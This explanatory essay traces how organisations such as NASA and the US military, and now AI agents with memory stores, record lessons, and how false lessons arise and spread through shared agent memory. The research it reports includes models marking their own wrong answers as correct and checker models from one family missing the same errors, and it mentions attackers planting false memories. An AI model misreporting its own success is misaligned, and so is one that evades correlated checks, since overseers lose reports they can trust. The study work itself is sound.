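| Awareness | 27% had not known that LLIS existed | 10 of 28 knew of the requirement to contribute lessons |
| Contributions | 23% had submitted a lesson in the past two years | 12 of 28 had contributed |
| Usefulness | 53% found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time | 16 of 28 had used LLIS, and 6 of them called it useful |

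The surveys covered different groups and asked different questions, so they can't show whether use rose or fell. Both found that many managers ignored a system NASA had told them to use, and that most who tried it got little from it.

Finding a relevant lesson took too long. In 2002 NASA's database held more than 900 lessons, and one official told GAO that going through them took about two weeks. NASA did not review old entries after accepting them. Some later managers thought their spacecraft were too unusual for other projects' lessons to apply. One manager found nothing useful but could say "that we had checked this box".

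Managers told GAO that they had no time to write down lessons and that admitting a mistake could damage a career. One manager told the NASA Office of Inspector General that projects had no budget for recording lessons and that teams broke up soon after launch. NASA made recording lessons harder in 2007 when it stopped requiring them throughout a project and asked for them only at the end, by which time the original manager might have left.

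NASA managers made little use of LLIS, but they told GAO that they learned from the past in other ways, mainly through engineering reviews, project briefings and conversations with colleagues. Their first choice of improvement was mentoring. One manager in the later survey had put nothing in LLIS because the project applied its lessons directly to the next satellite in the same series. These managers had years of experience and could ask others who had more. A stateless agent has neither advantage, so it may need written lessons more than they did.

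Ford's managers had more reason to use their company's database. Ford expected every plant to raise productivity by 5% a year, and the database suggested ways to do it. According to GAO, the managers also trusted the entries because company experts had checked them. NASA's entries went through checks too, so checking alone was not enough to get people to consult them.

### From after-action reviews to shared databases

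The US Army learns from exercises through after-action reviews, in which a unit discusses how what happened compared with what it planned, and why. At the Army's large training centres, observers and electronic instruments record the exercise, so the discussion does not rely only on memory. A written after-action report then sets out the exercise's aims, successes and problems, along with recommended actions.

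Those reports, along with independent observers' evaluations, go to the Center for Army Lessons Learned. GAO's *Military Training* (1995) describes a staff of about 25 who looked for patterns across exercises and published them in bulletins and newsletters. The Army's 18 specialist schools could then change their training or Army doctrine, the official guidance on how to operate.

The Defense Department has used the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS) since 2006 for operations that involve several services. The Army and the regional commands contribute to it to varying degrees. *Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems* (Weber, Aha and colleagues, 2000) describes an earlier joint record with separate fields for the observation, a discussion of it, the lesson and the recommended action. An agent's note often contains only the lesson, so a later reader has less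 information for deciding whether it still applies.

For the 1995 audit, GAO spent a year reading lessons in the services' databases, checking samples of corrective actions, and interviewing programme managers and unit leaders. Its findings on the Army came mostly from an earlier audit.

Many lessons never reached a database. Marine Corps officials estimated that they received less than half of the after-action reports on major exercises. Other lessons were stored but rarely read. One Air Force command had more than 4,000 lessons but received about one request a week in 1994. Its units had to request lessons by mail, and one unit the auditors visited did not know its command had a database.

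The Navy's database rejected lessons that resembled earlier ones. This kept the database tidy, but it also meant nobody could tell from it which problems kept coming back. IBM's altk-evolve preserves this information in its support counts.

Later audits found similar problems. For GAO's *Operational Contract Support* (2015), auditors visited all six regional commands to ask about lessons on using contractors, on whom the military had spent billions of dollars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The services other than the Army were generally not collecting these lessons. JLLIS also had no label or set place for them, which made them hard to find.

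In January 2017, the Marine Corps moved F-35 fighters to Japan, the aircraft's first overseas posting. Washington Technology's *What the F-35 can teach us about not sharing lessons learned* (2018) reports that GAO criticised the Marines and the Defense Department for failing to share what they learned. According to HSToday, a security news site, Air Force and Navy officials said they recorded lessons from their own F-35 deployments, but the F-35 programme did not pass lessons on to all the services. Erwin's *Massive volumes of 'lessons learned' not put to use* describes another GAO investigation, which found that defence planners did not consistently use past lessons when they wrote or revised plans.

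### Lessons observed and lessons learned

People who run these programmes often call a lesson "observed" when someone has noticed a problem and written it down, and "learned" only when people have changed what they do and the change has worked. By this definition, most entries in a "lessons learned" database are only observations.

The Defense Department's joint lessons-learned programme has four phases: discovery, validation, integration and evaluation. Integration means changing training, equipment, policy or doctrine, and evaluation should show whether the change solved the problem. GAO found in 1995 that regional commanders seldom used exercises to test whether they had solved earlier problems. The Army's schools said they used lessons to revise their courses, but did not track which lessons led to which changes.

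NASA had the same gap in its records. In 2002 it counted visits and searches but not how often projects applied a lesson. Ten years later, NASA's Chief Engineer cited monthly usage figures to defend the roughly $750,000 a year that LLIS cost, but the NASA Office of Inspector General remained sceptical. Search counts don't measure whether anyone did anything differently. Neither audit of NASA compared projects that used the database with projects that did not.

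The US intervention in Somalia in the early 1990s is a clear case of lessons that stayed at the first stage. The Air Force sent a communications system for its airlift there without qualified operators or training guides, which delayed essential messages. A 1993 lessons report noted that the same thing had happened in the Gulf in 1990 and 1991. Another Air Force report, quoted by GAO, concluded that "we end up paying again to achieve the same undesirable results" and found that the joint database already contained almost every problem that came up in Somalia.

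NASA's best-known example is harder to interpret. After the Mars Observer mission failed, NASA recognised that a spacecraft should send data about its condition during critical events. Seven years after that mission, the designers of the Mars Polar Lander gave it no way to send this data during descent. The lander, which cost $113 million to develop, disappeared in December 1999. Investigators concluded that its engines had probably shut down early because a false signal from the legs indicated that it had landed.

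Following the earlier lesson could have provided data on what went wrong, though it would not have saved the lander. It is also unclear whether anyone had forgotten the lesson. NASA's investigators blamed the Mars failures partly on tight budgets and schedules, and designers who knew the lesson well might still have left out the equipment to save money, in which case a better memory system would not have helped.

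The Army at first failed to act on what it knew about friendly fire, but later did. According to GAO's *Army Training* (1993), when fighting broke out in the Persian Gulf, the Army hurried to fix training problems that could lead soldiers to fire on their own side. It had identified most of those problems two years earlier but had not corrected them. The Army later analysed friendly-fire incidents at its National Training Center from 1990 to 1993 and drew up a plan to reduce them. Incidents there fell by more than half.

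This is the strongest success in the audits, but GAO gives no counts and measures the fall from two different starting points, the start of the plan and 1990. If 1990 is correct, part of the fall may have come before the plan. Besides publishing the lesson, the Army had to look for a pattern in the incidents, decide which problem mattered most, and make a plan to correct it.

### Delivering a lesson at the moment of decision

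Some researchers thought better software could solve part of the problem. In their survey *Intelligent lessons learned systems*, Weber, Aha and Becerra-Fernandez (2001) blamed the storage of lessons as free text in systems separate from the work they were supposed to improve. They wanted software to deliver a lesson when someone was making the relevant decision, instead of waiting for that person to search.

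In *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap*, Aha, Weber and colleagues explain why relying on people to search a lessons database fails. This approach assumes that people believe the database is worth using, have the time and skill to find the right lesson, can interpret and apply it correctly, and remember to look when they need it. After talking to staff and intended users at several organisations, including NASA and the Navy, the researchers considered all four assumptions unrealistic.

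An organisation can avoid the search by writing a lesson into its doctrine, but some lessons are exceptions that do not fit a general rule. It can also email lessons to staff, who then have to remember them until they are needed. Aha and colleagues built a third option into HICAP, a program that helps military planners break a mission into smaller tasks. Each lesson had four parts: the task it concerned, the conditions in which it applied, a suggestion, and its source. When a planner reached that task in similar conditions, the program displayed the suggestion, which the planner could apply immediately. One lesson was to increase the standard medical supplies by a third in a tropical climate.

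To test the system, the researchers simulated a planner who prepared 100 civilian evacuations, with and without 11 lessons drawn from a Navy database of 5,120. They ran each plan through a program that estimated the results ten times. With the lessons, the average operation took 32 hours 48 minutes instead of 39 hours 50 minutes, and casualties among evacuees fell from 11.48% to 8.69%.

These figures are weak evidence for delivering lessons automatically. The test compared having lessons with having none, so it could not show that automatic delivery was better than search. The researchers had also used relevant lessons to build the program that scored the plans, which made it likely that following the lessons would help. They reported the time savings as significant at the 10% level, but their test statistics (1.60 for the whole operation and 1.39 for the time until medical help arrived)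 reach that level only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that lessons make plans slower.

The approach also takes a lot of preparation, since someone has to define the task and conditions for every lesson. It works only where people make their decisions in software that can detect those conditions.

### How far the precedent applies to agents

An agent already works in software, so its scaffold can do what HICAP did and place the cost-code rule in the context window as soon as a Research claim arrives. A language model can also read free text, so nobody has to define the conditions first. The agent does not have to decide that the notes are worth its time. At 300 tokens each, NASA's 900 lessons would fill about a quarter of a one-million-token window. NASA's low readership is therefore poor evidence that agents will neglect their notes, although retrieval can still miss the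 right note and models do not always act on what they read.

Agents also don't face some of the obstacles that keep people from writing down lessons. A scaffold can require an agent to write a note after every run, before the record of that run disappears, and the agent has no career to protect.

This makes selection harder, because notes that take almost no effort to write can pile up quickly. One NASA manager complained of having to sort through irrelevant lessons to find a few "jewels". An agent can read the irrelevant lessons too, but they make it more expensive to run and can make its work worse, as happened with IBM's weakest model.

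Agents' lessons are in some ways easier to validate than NASA's. NASA can't launch the same mission twice to test a lesson, but a company can run an agent on the same task with and without one, as Daedalus did with its accepted lessons. That requires a task the company can safely repeat and a reliable way to judge the result. If either is missing, an agent's lesson usually gets less scrutiny than one of NASA's before it is stored, and the agent may be more likely than a busy manager to follow it.

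Ownership may be the hardest problem to solve with software. The person who ran LLIS in 2002 had several other duties, so the system got little attention beyond what kept it running. Someone also needs the authority to act on a lesson. The expense agent can record that Research claims need a cost code, but only the finance department can correct the form that marks the field as optional. If every agent reads the note and fills in the code, the finance system stops rejecting claims, and the department may never learn that its form is wrong.

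## How mistaken lessons arise and persist

The expense agent's note about cost codes is correct, but the agent would follow a false note just as readily. It keeps nothing of the run that produced a note, so unless the note includes the evidence, a later run can't distinguish a tested rule from a guess. An agent can come to write something false in at least four ways:

- A chance outcome. The usual upload service fails once because of a network fault, and the agent notes that it should use a less reliable one.
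- A wrong verdict on success. The finance system accepts a claim with another project's code, and the agent records that code as the right one.
- A rule stretched beyond its case. Research needs cost codes, and the agent concludes that every department does.
- An unchecked guess recorded as fact. A payment arrives late, and the agent writes that the manager had not approved it, without looking.

Notes that were once true and have gone out of date are a separate problem.

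### Lessons from a chance failure

Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (October 2026) isolated the effect of chance in 256 synthetic worlds, each with a recurring task such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index. In each world, two tools could do the task at the same cost. In a log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool, one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

1. In a scripted run, an agent used one of the two tools, and Nakayashiki assigned it either a success or a temporary failure.
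2. A model read the record of that run and wrote a lesson, following ReasoningBank's published instructions with small changes.
3. A new session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item.
4. The model named the tool it would use first on the next run.

The memory item could be the lesson from that run, a lesson from the same run with the opposite outcome, a true but irrelevant fact, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the protocol before starting. The 11 models gave 90,084 valid answers.

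One more failure should hardly affect the choice. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, the estimated reliability of a tool after s successes in n runs is

$$\hat p=\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

For a tool with 270 successes in 300 runs, the estimated success rate is 271/302, or 0.897. One more failure lowers it to 271/303, or 0.894. It would take 86 failures in a row to bring the estimate below 0.70, and the agent should suspect long before then that the tool has broken.

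The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

| Memory item | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| Lesson written from that failure | 11.6% |
| Lesson written from a success | 0.4% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Bare instruction to use the worse tool | 17.6% |

The lesson added no observations about the tools beyond those in the log, yet it led to a worse choice in about one run in nine. The same lesson had almost no effect (0.2%) when the model read it after a successful run.

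Some of those choices were defensible. In half of the worlds, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events. The other half had no such note, so a model could reasonably have taken a recent failure as a sign that the tool was currently broken. The effect was 18.1 percentage points without the note and 4.2 points with it.

Good luck had no comparable effect. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may be responsible for the difference, since after a failure they require the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes a mistake. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason when it chose the better tool but not when it chose the worse one.

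### Differences between models and instructions

With the lesson in view, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 13 of 256 worlds and GPT-6 Luna in 8, but neither did when they had the irrelevant fact instead. The other six models were more susceptible.

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. One added a note asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand. The other used the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after a chance failure.

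| Model | Lesson, standard instructions | Lesson, single instruction | Lesson, with the note on decisions | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
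| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |

The single instruction did better on average, but neither change helped Mistral. Both changes may also lead models to ignore signs that a tool has really got worse. The study could not detect this because none of its failures reflected a real decline in a tool, so a model that had learned to ignore every failure would have scored perfectly.

The lessons themselves were often sensible. In one world, Qwen wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should try the other tool in the same run. The next session applied this advice to a new run and started with the worse tool, which had succeeded 196 times out of 365, compared with 309 for the better one. Grok drew a broader and more dubious lesson from one failure: "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote in one lesson that a single failure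 was "expected variance".

Grok and Kimi almost always ignored the bare instruction to use the worse tool, but their own lessons still misled them. A company that tests its agents only with planted instructions could miss this weakness.

The experiment covers one lesson, read once, in a forced choice between two tools that the models never ran. Each model read only its own lessons, so the results can't show whether Qwen writes worse lessons than Opus or trusts its lessons more. No model received a plain restatement of the failure without advice, which might have had some of the same effect. Every model had a reliable log to check the lesson against, which made the test easier. The expense agent has no count of how often each upload service has worked, and might rely on a note much more heavily.

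People make a related mistake called outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked people to rate decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate. They rated the same decision more highly when it turned out well, although they had the same information about the risks either way. The models showed something similar after bad luck but not after good luck. The comparison is loose because Baron and Hershey's participants were judging someone else's decision, while the models were choosing what to do next.

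### Wrong verdicts on success

When nobody tells an agent whether it succeeded, a model often has to grade the work. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The researchers did not check every model's answers the same way, so these figures cannot be used to rank the models.

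A second opinion from another model did not help much. Asadolahi and colleagues had three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes recheck Haiku's answers, and compared them with a checker that looked up outside evidence. They measured how well each checker's verdicts correlated with the truth, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.29 for the largest GPT-5.4 model, 0.20 for the average of the three models, and 0.76 for the checker with outside evidence.

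The GPT models and Haiku tended to be wrong about the same answers. A vote among several models does not cancel out errors they share. The expense agent would do better to look up a doubtful code in the budget spreadsheet than to ask another model whether it is right.

### IBM's pagination guideline

An agent can also draw too broad a rule from a correct observation. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Ye and colleagues read agents' memories and found plausible advice that did not apply, such as recommending an API in an environment where the agent had only a browser. They suspect that vague descriptions of the task and its setting contribute to such notes.

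IBM's system produced a subtler example from its practice runs on AppWorld. Many services return long lists in pages, so an agent has to keep requesting pages until it has the whole list. The system derived a guideline to "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned". Under this guideline, if the limit is 20, a page with 13 items must be the last.

The rule works only if the agent knows the page limit. In one task the agent assumed the limit was 20, but the service returned five items per page by default. When the first page had only five items, the agent treated it as the last page and missed the rest. It had completed the same task without any memory.

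Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent sets the page limit itself and continues until a page comes back empty. The agent then completed the original task, and its success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% (42 of 63) to 73.0% (46 of 63). By IBM's own standard, that increase is small enough to be chance, but the agent's success on the original task has a clear explanation.

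This guideline had a high support count, so many runs seemed to agree on it. That would be strong evidence if the runs were independent. Suppose that a run is four times as likely to produce a certain lesson if the lesson is true as if it is false. Five independent runs that agree would then multiply the odds that it is true by

$$4^5=1{,}024$$

But if all five runs reached the lesson through the same assumption, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds rise only by a factor of four. IBM's runs shared a model, a set of apps and a style of task. If the model habitually assumes a limit of 20, it will do so in every run. The rule may even have been right in every practice run that produced it. The count would then only measure how often the practice tasks suited the rule.

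A high support count means that a situation comes up often, so the lesson is worth checking carefully. IBM's system had no way to mark a guideline as contradicted or harmful. Jayaram and colleagues now consider a signal of correctness or recency the most important thing it lacked, and they would not leave a memory system running unattended without one.

### Copying past work

A false lesson in an agent's memory can affect the later runs that might have exposed it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store complete past tasks and read the most similar ones as examples. They found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following.

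Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so this correlation alone does not prove that agents copy blindly. Experiments that change what agents store provide better evidence. Xiong and colleagues gave three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, a starting set of 100 to 180 examples and tracked four storage policies over 1,200 to 2,392 tasks each.

| What the agent added to its store | Health-record questions | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
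|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything made the first two agents worse than storing nothing new. As the store grows, the agent more often finds a close match to copy, and bad examples become as easy to find as good ones. When a model chose what to keep, the health-record agent improved greatly, but the driving agent still did worse than it had with its original examples. Checking against the correct answer was the only method that helped all three agents, and few workplaces could do that for every task.

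Asadolahi and colleagues worked out how far such errors can build up. Their agent wrote database queries for 1,534 questions, graded each query itself, and read the four most similar earlier queries, with their grades, before writing the next. It passed 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones. The more wrong queries it had read as trusted examples, the more often it failed. If p is the share of trusted entries that are wrong, its error rate e and the share of wrong entries among newly trusted ones, q, were roughly

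$$e=0.32+0.38\,p,\qquad q=\frac{0.76\,e}{0.76\,e+0.90\,(1-e)}$$

With no wrong entries to read, the agent fails 32% of the time, and lenient grading makes 28% of the newly trusted entries wrong. Reading those entries raises the agent's error rate, so the share of wrong entries rises to 39%, then 43%, and settles at about 45%. The researchers found 42% in the real store. This feedback made the share of wrong entries about one and a half times what lenient grading alone would have produced.

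Even with this store, the agent answered 54.0% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the 52.4% it answered without memory. Asadolahi and colleagues then lowered the grade of any query that failed to run, returned nothing when the question called for an answer, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question, which suggested the agent had copied it from an earlier task. These simple checks, which didn't use the correct answers, raised accuracy to 56.9%, nearly tripling the gain from memory.

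### Lessons that escape testing

A false lesson can also last because nothing contradicts it. If the expense agent stops using a good upload service after one failure, it collects no more evidence about that service. The opposite mistake is easier to discover, since an agent that trusts a bad service keeps using it and keeps seeing it fail. Lessons about what to avoid may therefore need deliberate retesting.

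Harmless rituals escape notice too. Suppose the agent added a polite comment to a claim, saw the claim go through, and wrote down that comments help. If the finance system would have accepted such claims anyway, every later success seems to confirm the note. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning in *Organizational Learning* (1988): people feel sure they have learned something but are wrong about what caused the result. For example, a company in a booming market may credit its success to whatever strategy it was following.

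Nakayashiki's models did not become superstitious after a lucky success, but they had a log that showed how poor the tool was. An agent has no such log for the polite comment. It could test the comment by leaving it off a few claims, but it would first have to doubt the note.

### The wrong map note

A false note may persist even when it is directly contradicted. Anthropic found an example while Claude was playing *Pokémon Red* with a folder of notes. According to 机器之心, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the road they came from.

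Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as its landmark. The building is west of Mt. Moon, but Claude wrote that it was to the east. When Claude left the building, it therefore decided that it had already passed Mt. Moon and noted that this part of the game was finished. A few steps later, Claude fell off the ledge.

That fall should have made Claude doubt the map, but its navigation tool did not show the ledge, so Claude concluded that it had walked too far west and kept the note. It fell three times in all. After the third fall, it wrote that it should stop rather than keep going in circles, but an automatic message told it to continue. It went back to an earlier town for supplies and never reached Cerulean City, the next destination.

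Anthropic then ran its consolidation process, dreaming, on the folder with the wrong note. Claude compared its notes with the records of its earlier sessions, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. With the corrected note, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and later reached Cerulean City.

This is one episode in one game, but it shows why keeping the original records matters. A process that only merged and tidied the notes would have had nothing to check the wrong location against. Records are less useful for correcting a lesson drawn from bad luck, because the tool really did fail. To correct it, the agent would also have to look at all the times the tool had worked.

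## How mistaken lessons spread across many agents

The wrong note about Mt. Moon misled only the agent that wrote it. Companies often want many agents to read and write one memory store so that a lesson learned by one helps all the others, but a false lesson spreads the same way.

Suppose following a false rule about cost codes makes 5% of expense claims wrong. A clerk who follows the rule and files 20 claims a day gets an average of one wrong each day. If 200 agents follow the same rule from a shared playbook and each file 20 claims a day, they get about 200 wrong each day.

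Sharing also makes it more likely that agents have a false rule to follow. If each agent has a 1% chance of drawing the wrong conclusion and keeps its own notes, about two of the 200 will hold the rule, and together they will spoil two claims a day. In a shared store, one agent's mistake is enough. The probability that at least one agent makes it is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

so the agents spoil about 173 claims a day on average. This is a worst case, in which nobody checks the notes and every agent follows what it reads.

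### Why agents miss one another's errors

When a company has agents check each other's work, the checkers are more likely to miss the same errors if they all read the same playbook. Three checkers that each miss 20% of errors would all miss the same error only 0.8% of the time (0.2³) if they erred independently. But if their shared playbook contains the false rule, each checker will see that a claim follows the rule and approve it.

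Hiding the playbook from the checkers removes only part of the problem, because copies of one model also share weights. Even models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. For an average of n equally accurate forecasts whose errors have correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasts is

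$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With three models and a correlation of 0.78, this comes to about 1.2. Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, since a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong at once. But on questions of fact, the GPT models that rechecked Haiku's answers also tended to miss the errors Haiku had missed.

### March's model of a shared code

Organisations had a version of this problem long before AI agents. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation whose members learn from a shared "code" of procedures, norms and rules while the code learns from them. It works as follows:

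1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each of which is either 1 or −1.
2. Each of 50 members starts with a random belief about every fact, which may be right, wrong or no opinion. The code starts with no opinion on anything.
3. In each period, wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's opinion with probability p₁.
4. The code learns only from members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, it may switch to their view.

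The probability that the code switches is

$$1-(1-p_2)^k$$

where p₂ is how readily the code learns, and k is the number of these better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, the code switches 87.5% of the time.

Eventually the members' beliefs and the code become identical, including any errors, and nothing changes after that. March found that the organisation ended up with more correct beliefs when members adopted the code slowly, especially if the code itself learned fast. The code can learn only from members whose beliefs differ from it, and fast adoption leaves few of them. With p₁ at 0.9, a member who is right when the code is wrong has a 1% chance of still holding that view after two periods, compared with 81% when p₁ is 0.1.

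A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a group whose members all learned at the mixture's average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, while the fast learners benefited most from it. March pointed out that people have no personal incentive to be slow learners, but a company with 200 agents could assign ten of them to work without the playbook. Those ten would make mistakes that the notes could have prevented.

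Staff turnover also helped in the model, provided that members adopted the code quickly and not too many left at once. Members with long tenure knew more on average than new recruits, but they had less to teach the organisation because what they knew was more likely to be in the code already. When reality kept changing and nobody left, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell to the level of chance. Replacing about 10% of members each period prevented this.

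Parts of this model fit agents well. An agent that reads the playbook at the start of every run adopts most of it immediately, so p₁ is close to 1. Each run is also like a new recruit, but it has the same weights as the last one and has read the playbook before starting work. March noted that turnover is much less useful when recruits already resemble the organizational code.

Other assumptions in March's model do not fit agents. The model assumes that nobody ever observes reality, but the expense agent learns of a mistake when the finance system rejects a claim, and that can break a false consensus. It also assumes that the better-informed members can always be identified, whereas a playbook has only the verdicts on past runs, which are often wrong. The model is therefore too pessimistic about mistakes with visible results and may be too optimistic about other mistakes.

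March's model also shows a benefit of sharing. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* emphasises that a well-organised group can learn in situations where its members could not learn alone.

### How often agents repeat a false shared memory

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines false consensus as a state in which the share of agents that have adopted an error stays above a set threshold for several rounds. Little research examines how ordinary mistakes, rather than attacks, reach that point through shared memory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, found no earlier benchmark that ran a team of agents, logged what each agent read and wrote, and measured whether the others believed it.

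The researchers had six agents work together for six rounds. The agents received documents, some of them false, about invented situations and proposed claims for a shared store. Another copy of the model then answered questions using only that store. They ran 100 set-ups with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

When the store held one false claim and no true one, the models had no other source to consult and repeated the false claim 97% to 99% of the time. When the store also held a true claim, 15% of answers gave only the false version, and another 29% gave both. With three or more false claims and one true claim, the share that gave only a false version rose to 42%.

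The team also tested agents that could not read the shared store while they worked. Claude's agents then proposed about 2.2 claims per set-up instead of 8.3, but the number of false claims entering the store hardly changed (27 compared with 28). Reading the store had mostly led agents to repeat its contents. Counting how many agents agreed would therefore have made each claim look much better supported, though there was no more evidence for it.

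Several rules for admitting claims did poorly. The table shows the results with Claude Opus 5.

| Condition for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 67% | 53% |
| The model approves it | 47% | 44% |
| Two sources support it after near-copies are merged | 25% | 11% |
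| A current, authoritative source supports it and nothing contradicts it | 12% | 35% |

Only the last rule admitted true claims more often than false ones, and it depended on accurate labels. In a separate test with all four models, the model answering questions repeated the claim in a reworded false document 70% of the time when the document was labeled as coming from an official register, and never when it was labeled as an ordinary web page. The rule that merges near-copies blocked exact duplicates but usually let reworded copies through.

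These results concern false statements in documents, which may spread differently from false lessons that agents draw from their own work. An agent with tools can also check some claims for itself. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), only some of the agents in a debate received a misleading passage. Li, Wang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a majority can correct misinformed agents. When agents share a playbook, they all receive the same false note, so there is no correctly informed majority to correct it.

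### GitHub's test with false memories

GitHub tested whether Copilot's agents could catch false facts in their shared memory. It added facts that contradicted a project's code, with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent lines. In every test case, the agents checked the citations, noticed the contradiction and stored a corrected version. GitHub did not report how many cases it tried.

It also ran a less artificial test in which Copilot built up its own memories from old tasks, with extra memories from work that teams had abandoned. Memory still improved code review. Precision (the share of Copilot's comments that were right) rose by 3%, and recall (the share of problems it found) rose by 4%.

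Citation checks are best at catching facts like the planted ones, which plainly lacked evidence. But when Li, Wang and colleagues tried a published consistency check on Claude's agents, it rejected none of the false claims, because each came with a source that supported it. Attackers can also plant false memories, and a shared store would expose more agents to them.

### Facts lost when agents write at the same time

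A shared store can also lose true information. If two agents open the same table, add different facts and save their versions, the later save may erase the earlier agent's work. In a contract-analysis task that Anthropic ran, agents updating one table at the same time kept only 41 of the 57 required facts, Lorica reports. When the agents rebuilt the store with a page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word, it held all 57. Because the rebuild introduced both separate pages and exact quotation, some of the missing facts may have been lost through careless summarising rather than overwriting.

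Such gaps can mislead later agents. An agent that finds no termination clause in the table may conclude that the contract doesn't have one.

Databases have long had ways to handle simultaneous writes. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes while they reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the original project, dozens of agents had kept each statement and its proof in a separate file, much like the page for each contract. A program checked every proof the agents submitted, so an error in their notes could waste time but not enter the finished proof.

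However, ordinary database methods can waste agents' work. When two changes conflict, a database typically cancels one and runs it again. Rerunning a bank transfer takes almost no time, but an agent may lose several minutes of reasoning that the company has already paid for. In *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, an article from the database company Chroma, Escriva reports that an early version of Chroma's memory product resolved conflicts with Git, the standard version-control system for code. That version threw away more finished work than anything else the company tried.

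### Gains from shared experience

In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which each agent has its own store of experience and also contributes to a shared one. They used GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps and tools. Average accuracy on 60 new questions was 40.4% with two agents contributing experience, 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight. Each agent contributed experience from 20 practice questions, so the larger groups had also practised more, and the improvement could come from the number of agents, the extra practice or both.

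On 301 other questions, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 145 correctly with no memory and 157 with XferAgent. With five other memory systems, it answered between 126 and 143, fewer than with no memory. XferAgent's advantage could be partly luck, because in a test on 45 questions, changes that didn't affect which notes the agent received moved the score by up to five questions.

XferAgent records how tasks turned out when each lesson was in the agent's context window. An agent starts with other agents' results and gives more weight to its own as they accumulate:

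$$\text{score}=\frac{z+\kappa s}{n+\kappa}$$

Here n is how many times the agent has used the lesson, z is its total score on those tasks, s is the average result for other agents, and κ sets how much their results count. If κ is 4, other agents succeeded 90% of the time with a lesson, and this agent succeeded once in four attempts, the lesson's score falls from 0.90 to 0.58. When the researchers removed these outcome scores from the ranking, correct answers dropped back to 145.

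This lets an agent stop following a shared lesson that fails in its own work. But every lesson in the context window gets credit for a success, even one that made no difference, so a useless but harmless lesson could earn a high score. The study did not measure how far false lessons spread.

### One correction for every agent

A correction can reach 200 agents as easily as an error can. If a manager tells 200 human clerks that Sales does not need cost codes, some will miss the message and others will keep using the codes out of habit. With a shared playbook, the manager changes one line, and every agent that starts a run afterwards reads the new version.

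Whether this benefit outweighs the risk depends largely on how people discover mistakes. Suppose that each spoiled claim has a 1% chance of leading someone to the false rule, so that discovery takes 100 spoiled claims on average. One agent with its own notes takes 100 working days to spoil that many, while 200 agents with a shared rule take half a day. With separate notes, someone has to discover the rule in two agents' notes, and about 200 claims are spoiled. With a shared store, the average is about 87, because one discovery is enough and there is some chance that no agent ever writes the rule.

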